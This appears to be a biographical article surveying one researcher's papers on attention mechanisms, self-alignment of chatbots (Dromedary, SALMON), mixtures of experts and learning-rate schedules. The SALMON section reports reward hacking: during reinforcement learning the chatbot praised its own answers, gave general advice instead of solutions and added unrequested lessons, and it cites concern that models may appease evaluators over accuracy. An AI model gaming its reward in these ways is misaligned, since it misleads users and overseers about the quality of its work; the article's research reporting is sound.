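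The forecast was wrong. Language models kept improving as they grew, and some of the evidence comes from Shen's own later work. *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (Tan, Courville and colleagues, 2024), on which he is the last author, reports results for several baseline models with ordinary softmax attention. One with 1.2 billion parameters solved 27.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. One with 28.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 times as much text, solved 70.4%. The larger model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, but it had no built-in grammar.

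His complaint about new combinations has held up better. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) used linguistic transformations to build a dataset of sentences and study how language models learn abstract structure. They found that learning such structure correlates with success on complex reasoning tasks. This supports Shen's view that structure matters, although the models learned it from data. As he would have expected, the models still had limited ability to combine what they had learned in new ways.

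### Stick-breaking attention

The paper by Tan and colleagues mainly addresses very long inputs, another weakness on Shen's list. A standard transformer needs extra information about word order because softmax attention alone treats a text as an unordered collection. The usual method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), adjusts the queries and keys according to their positions, but it often fails on texts longer than those in training.

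Stick-breaking attention builds order into the weights themselves. Imagine a stick of length 1. The network starts with the word just before the current one and works backwards. Each word gets a fraction β of what is left of the stick, depending on its relevance. The weight of an earlier word i for the current word j is

A_ij = β_ij × Π (1 − β_kj)

where the product covers every word k between the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the current word is "letters" and that β is 0.5 for "old", 0.8 for "reads", 0.5 for "sister" and 0.1 for "my". The weights are then 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.005, and 0.045 of the stick is left over. If two words are equally relevant, the nearer one gets at least as much weight. Once a word takes most of the stick, nothing further back can compete with it.

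The linguistic motivation for this preference goes back to PRPN, Shen's 2017 model, where a similar product limited access to earlier words. Tan and colleagues also cite work on artificial grammars in which transformers attended to the nearest symbol of the relevant kind. In "the letter my sister wrote", for example, the subject of "wrote" is the nearer noun. But the nearest noun is not always the subject. In "the letters in the drawer are old", the network must learn to give "drawer" a small β when it predicts the verb. Unlike StructFormer, stick-breaking leaves this to training and produces no tree.

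The team trained a model with about 350 million parameters on stretches of 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions kept improving as they lengthened the test text to 16,384 tokens, eight times the training length. The rival methods for handling position did worse, and most deteriorated on longer texts. The team also tried a task in which variables are repeatedly given new values and the model must recall the latest. Softmax with RoPE handled up to 128 variables, and stick-breaking handled 192, the most they tested.

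Stick-breaking also helped on ordinary tasks. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.3 to 10.8 and raised the average score on eight other tests from 63.3 to 64.1. In further experiments, which included small changes to the design, the average gain was 2.0 points for a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for one with 28.6 billion. The gain shrank with scale but did not turn into a loss, unlike the UDGN's gain on word prediction. Stick-breaking also slowed training from 29.5 billion tokens a day to 21 billion.

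Its success with long texts has limits, however. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) trained three stick-breaking models to recall items from lists of eight pairs, then tested them on longer lists. At 512 pairs, two models scored 98% and 94%, but the third scored 6%. At 4,096 pairs, none scored above 23%. The likely reason is that each irrelevant item takes a little of the stick. If every item takes 1% of what remains, less than 1% of the stick is left after 500 items. When the researchers set every β below 0.1 to zero, all three models scored above 90% at 4,096 pairs without retraining. They propose a strict yes-or-no rule, so that irrelevant items take nothing.

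## Self-alignment and language models at IBM

As a doctoral student in Montreal, Shen was already working with Chuang Gan, a researcher at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. *Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an artificial agent a version of Ordered Memory whose slots hold tasks instead of phrases. The top slot might hold "make a bridge", the middle one "get materials" and the lowest "get wood". As in the experiment from Shen's thesis, the agent learns by imitating demonstrations whose steps are not marked.

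At every step the network estimates the probability f_i that the task in slot i is finished. Its chance of picking up next at slot i is proportional to

π_i = (1 − f_i) × f_1 × … × f_{i−1}

which is high when that task is unfinished and everything below it is done. Suppose that f is 0.9 for "get wood", 0.2 for "get materials" and 0.1 for "make a bridge". The products are 0.10, 0.72 and 0.16, so the network will probably return to "get materials" and begin the next part of it, such as getting grass. A move up the slots marks a boundary between subtasks, much as heavy forgetting marks the end of a phrase in the ON-LSTM.

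In a grid world where the agent saw the whole map, the network matched 93% of time steps to the right subtask, compared with 86% for an earlier unsupervised method. The scores were 84% and 54% when the agent saw only its surroundings, and 87% and 45% when a robot arm pressed numbers on a pad. However, the researchers had to tell both methods how many subtasks to look for. When they also supplied the order of the subtasks, the network's score on the robot task fell to 82%, while another method designed to use that order scored 98%.

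### The alignment papers and their authors

At IBM, Shen and Gan turned to alignment, the problem of getting a model to act in line with human intentions and values, and co-wrote three papers on it between May 2023 and March 2024. By then Gan also had a post at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Zhiqing Sun, a Carnegie Mellon University doctoral student who interned at the lab, is first author of all three papers, sharing that position with Longhui Yu on the third. Shen is second author of the first two and third author of the last. Yiming Yang, from Sun's institute at Carnegie Mellon, co-wrote all three, and David Cox, the lab's IBM director, co-wrote the first two.

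Companies at the time usually aligned a chatbot in two steps. First, people wrote example answers for it to imitate. The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compared pairs of the chatbot's own answers. These comparisons trained a *reward model*, a network that scores another model's outputs, and reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot toward high scores. RLHF takes a great deal of human labour, and the three papers explore ways to reduce it. Their scores are outdated because today's models are far stronger, but their comparisons between methods are still of interest.

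### Dromedary

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the labour with a short set of written rules. In *self-alignment*, a model learns from responses or judgements that a model has produced under such rules. The team started from LLaMA-65B, a Meta model that could continue a text but had not been trained as an assistant, and named the result Dromedary.

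In the first of four stages, the model generated a large and varied set of practice questions. The team gave it 175 sample instructions to work from, along with 20 types of question that it would probably get wrong, such as those that need legal expertise or real-time information.

In the second stage, the model answers the requests using a prompt that contains sixteen principles and five worked examples. The examples show how to write "internal thoughts" before each answer. In one, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021, picks out the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, and replies that it cannot know.

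The third stage built the rules into the network. The team fine-tuned the original model on only the requests and final answers, without the principles, examples and thoughts. This freed more than 1,700 tokens in the prompt, and the fine-tuned model also did better on alignment tests than the original model with the full prompt. But its answers were often too short, so in the last stage the researchers prompted it to answer at length and trained the base model on the longer answers.

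People wrote fewer than 300 lines for all this, compared with about 77,000 annotations for OpenAI's InstructGPT. On a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Dromedary scored 83%, plain LLaMA 77% and ChatGPT 87%. Dromedary's largest gain over LLaMA was in harmlessness, from 71% to 91%. When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, Dromedary beat OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a much smaller model trained on ChatGPT conversations.

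Sun and colleagues also reported a record 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ahead of GPT-4. That comparison is doubtful, because they ranked the answers by a modified procedure and took GPT-4's score from OpenAI. They acknowledged that the last stage lowered the score on the first test from 85% to 83%, which they called a "verbose tax", and that Dromedary sometimes made up information, against its principles. They warned readers not to treat the method as a definitive guardrail.

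### SALMON

Self-alignment by imitation still lagged behind RLHF. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) added reinforcement learning, using a model's judgements instead of new human ones. The main obstacle was reward hacking. Any fixed reward model has weak spots, and training tends to exploit them, raising the chatbot's score without improving its answers. The usual remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons, as Meta did every week for Llama 2. SALMON's reward model instead takes written principles as part of its input, so researchers can change what it rewards by editing them.

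To train the reward model, the team sampled two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 prompts and had the chatbot judge which was better under one principle at a time. The strength of a preference is the difference between the log probabilities of choosing A and B, averaged over both orders of presentation. Each training example combines several principles, and the one with the largest difference in either direction decides the label. If the preference for A is 0.5 on conciseness, 0.3 on ethics and −2.0 on honesty, the label is B. The team also randomly replaced some principles with their opposites so that the reward model would learn to apply prohibitions.

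With x for the prompt, p for the principles and r for the reward model's score, the penalty in training is

−log σ(r(x, p, y₊) − r(x, p, y₋))

where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the other. It shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows.

During early reinforcement learning, the chatbot picked up three tricks, which were giving general advice instead of solutions, praising its own answers, and adding lessons nobody had requested. The researchers wrote a new principle against each and reported that these worked well, with no need to retrain the reward model. But they had found the tricks by inspecting the outputs, so the method still needed people to watch what the chatbot was learning.

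The team applied SALMON to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using six worked examples and 31 principles. The result, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 6.9, after training on more than 27,000 human demonstrations and 1.4 million human comparisons. ChatGPT scored 7.9. Dromedary-2 had already matched Meta's 6.9 before the reinforcement learning, using an improved version of the first paper's method, so SALMON accounts for only the last half point.

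Sun and colleagues list no human preference annotations for Dromedary-2 and collected no new ones, but they first trained its reward model on 160,000 existing human comparisons from Anthropic, along with 160,000 other preferences. This weakens their claim of "definitive confirmation" that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback. They also gave the chatbot a bonus for length, which may have raised its grades, since models used as judges tend to favour long answers. They left human evaluation for future work.

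The first limitations they list are made-up information and reasoning errors, which they thought might come from the reward model. A principle can specify that answers should be correct, but a reward model that cannot identify correct answers will not reward them reliably.

### Easy-to-hard generalization

All three papers raised concerns about tasks that people cannot judge well. *SALMON* warned that advanced models "may value appeasing human evaluators over ensuring accuracy". In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined one possible answer, in which people supervise only easy problems and a reward model judges the hard ones. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a reward model might cope with harder problems better than the model that writes the solutions.

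They tested this on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 came with solutions, but levels 4 and 5 had only questions. The base models were two sizes of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. The reward model learned to judge each step of a solution, and the best version also judged the final answer.

The reward model worked best in weighted voting. The language model writes many solutions, the reward model scores them, and the answer with the highest total score wins. Suppose three solutions give 12 as the answer, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. A simple majority picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15 by 1.3 to 0.5. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right on a 500-problem test. With training on the same levels, simple majority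 voting over 256 solutions got at most 46.0%. The gain from weighting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, as the idea predicts.

The team also used the reward model for reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which wrote one solution per problem.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
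| Imitation, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Reinforcement from final answers, easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Reinforcement with the reward model, all questions | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The last row beats imitation on all levels and an earlier record of 33.0%, set by a model that had supervision at every level. But almost all the improvement over the first row is on easy problems. On levels 4 and 5, the score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more problems out of 262. A different algorithm reached the same scores with only the easy questions, and did worse when the team added the hard ones. The evidence is therefore much stronger for choosing among solutions than for teaching a model to solve harder problems.

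Programming tests gave some further support. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with one attempt. This rose to 10.7% when a reward model, also trained only on introductory problems, selected one of sixteen attempts.

Sun and colleagues name the small range of models, datasets and subjects as a limitation, and call for more research on robustness. Their example solutions came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, as stand-ins for human work, so this was not alignment from scratch. The method may also work less well where harder tasks call for a different kind of judgement, because hard competition problems consist largely of the same kinds of step as easy ones.

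### ModuleFormer and JetMoE

Shen's other main subject at the lab was the cost of language models. One way to cut it is a *mixture of experts*, which has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. For each token x, a small network called a router scores the experts and keeps the best k. The output is

y = Σ g_e(x) × f_e(x)

where f_e(x) is the output of expert e and g_e(x) its weight. Experts with zero weight need no computation. Most such models have experts only in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Shen's models also have them in the attention layers, an idea from his 2022 work on mixtures of attention heads.

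Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, combined both kinds of expert with stick-breaking attention. Their training penalty pushes the model to use all its experts across a batch of text but only a few for any one token. With this penalty, the experts came to specialize in different kinds of text without subject labels. The smallest model had 4 billion parameters and used 350 million per token. It performed almost as well as an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model and processed twice as much text per second. After fine-tuning it on Python code, the team could remove 40% to 50% of its parameters without a loss in performance. The team said the main drawback was that the model needed more total parameters to match an ordinary one. *EMO* (2026), which is also about pretraining mixtures of experts so that modularity emerges, cites ModuleFormer.

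*JetMoE* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes JetMoE-8B, a larger successor to ModuleFormer that cost less than $100,000 to train. Shen is listed first and shares equal credit with Zhen Guo of MIT. Each layer has eight attention experts and eight feed-forward experts, and the router picks two of each. Each attention expert has its own query and output matrices, but all the attention experts in a layer share the keys and values, which saves computation. The team went back to softmax attention with RoPE and to a standard penalty for balancing the experts. Training took 30,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 13 days on the team's 96 chips.

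| | JetMoE-8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 7 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 2.2 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.25 trillion | 2 trillion |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.8 | 14.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-challenge) | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Average of six tests, including these two | 53.0 | 51.0 |

JetMoE's lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without it, JetMoE averages 58.1 and Llama 2 averages 58.3. JetMoE's training data included a set of more than 7 million generated school-mathematics problems, so the data may explain the lead better than the architecture does. Shen and colleagues say they could not afford experiments to separate the two. Still, drawing level with Llama 2 on the other five tests with about 70% less computation per token was a considerable achievement.

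The chat version scored 6.68 on MT-Bench, just ahead of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at 6.65. It learned from the answers and preferences of stronger models such as GPT-4, a dependence the Dromedary team had set out to avoid.

### Granite and the Power Scheduler

Shen's documented work on IBM's Granite family is on the code models. *Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) lists him fourth, after three authors who contributed equally. The models have 3 to 34 billion parameters and cover 116 programming languages. They were trained first on code alone, then on a mixture of high-quality code and ordinary text. Mishra and colleagues credit this two-phase approach to MiniCPM, a small language model from another team, and to a 2024 paper by Shen, most likely *JetMoE*. On a test of writing, fixing and explaining code, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored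 33.2%, compared with 21.3% for Google's CodeGemma.

In *Power Scheduler*, Shen, Stallone and colleagues (2024) studied how to set the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step of training changes a network. If the rate is too high, the network does not settle, and if it is too low, the network learns slowly. The common cosine schedule lowers the rate along a curve whose length engineers must fix in advance. MiniCPM's schedule holds the rate constant until a short final decay, so in theory training can stop at any time. But Shen's team found that the best constant rate depends on the amount of training text. With the batch size fixed, it was 0.0128 for 2 billion tokens and 0.0008 for 256 billion.

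Thousands of small experiments produced a formula for the best rate, given the batch size β and the total number of training tokens T:

η = β × 4.6 × T^(−0.51)

Four times as much text therefore calls for about half the rate. The Power Scheduler replaces the total with n, the number of tokens so far:

η(n) = min(0.02, β × 4 × n^(−0.51))

With a batch size of 1,024, the learning rate is about 0.0063 after 250 billion tokens and 0.0031 after a trillion. A warm-up precedes this curve and a final decay follows it, but nobody has to decide in advance when training will end.

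In a test with 1.2-billion-parameter models and a trillion tokens, the new schedule gave a perplexity of 13.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 13.9 for MiniCPM's schedule and 14.5 for cosine. Its average on six other tests was 58.2, compared with 57.6 for MiniCPM's and 57.7 for cosine. These gains are small, and the comparison may favour the new schedule because the team ran the other two with a peak learning rate of 0.01, following MiniCPM, whereas their own formula gives about 0.0036 for a constant rate in a run of that size. The evidence that the new schedule is convenient is stronger, since Shen and colleagues tuned it on a model with only 36 million parameters and the same settings worked for much larger models and for mixtures of experts.

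*Power Lines* (2025), which cites the Power Scheduler, extends this kind of law to batch size and weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters from growing too large.
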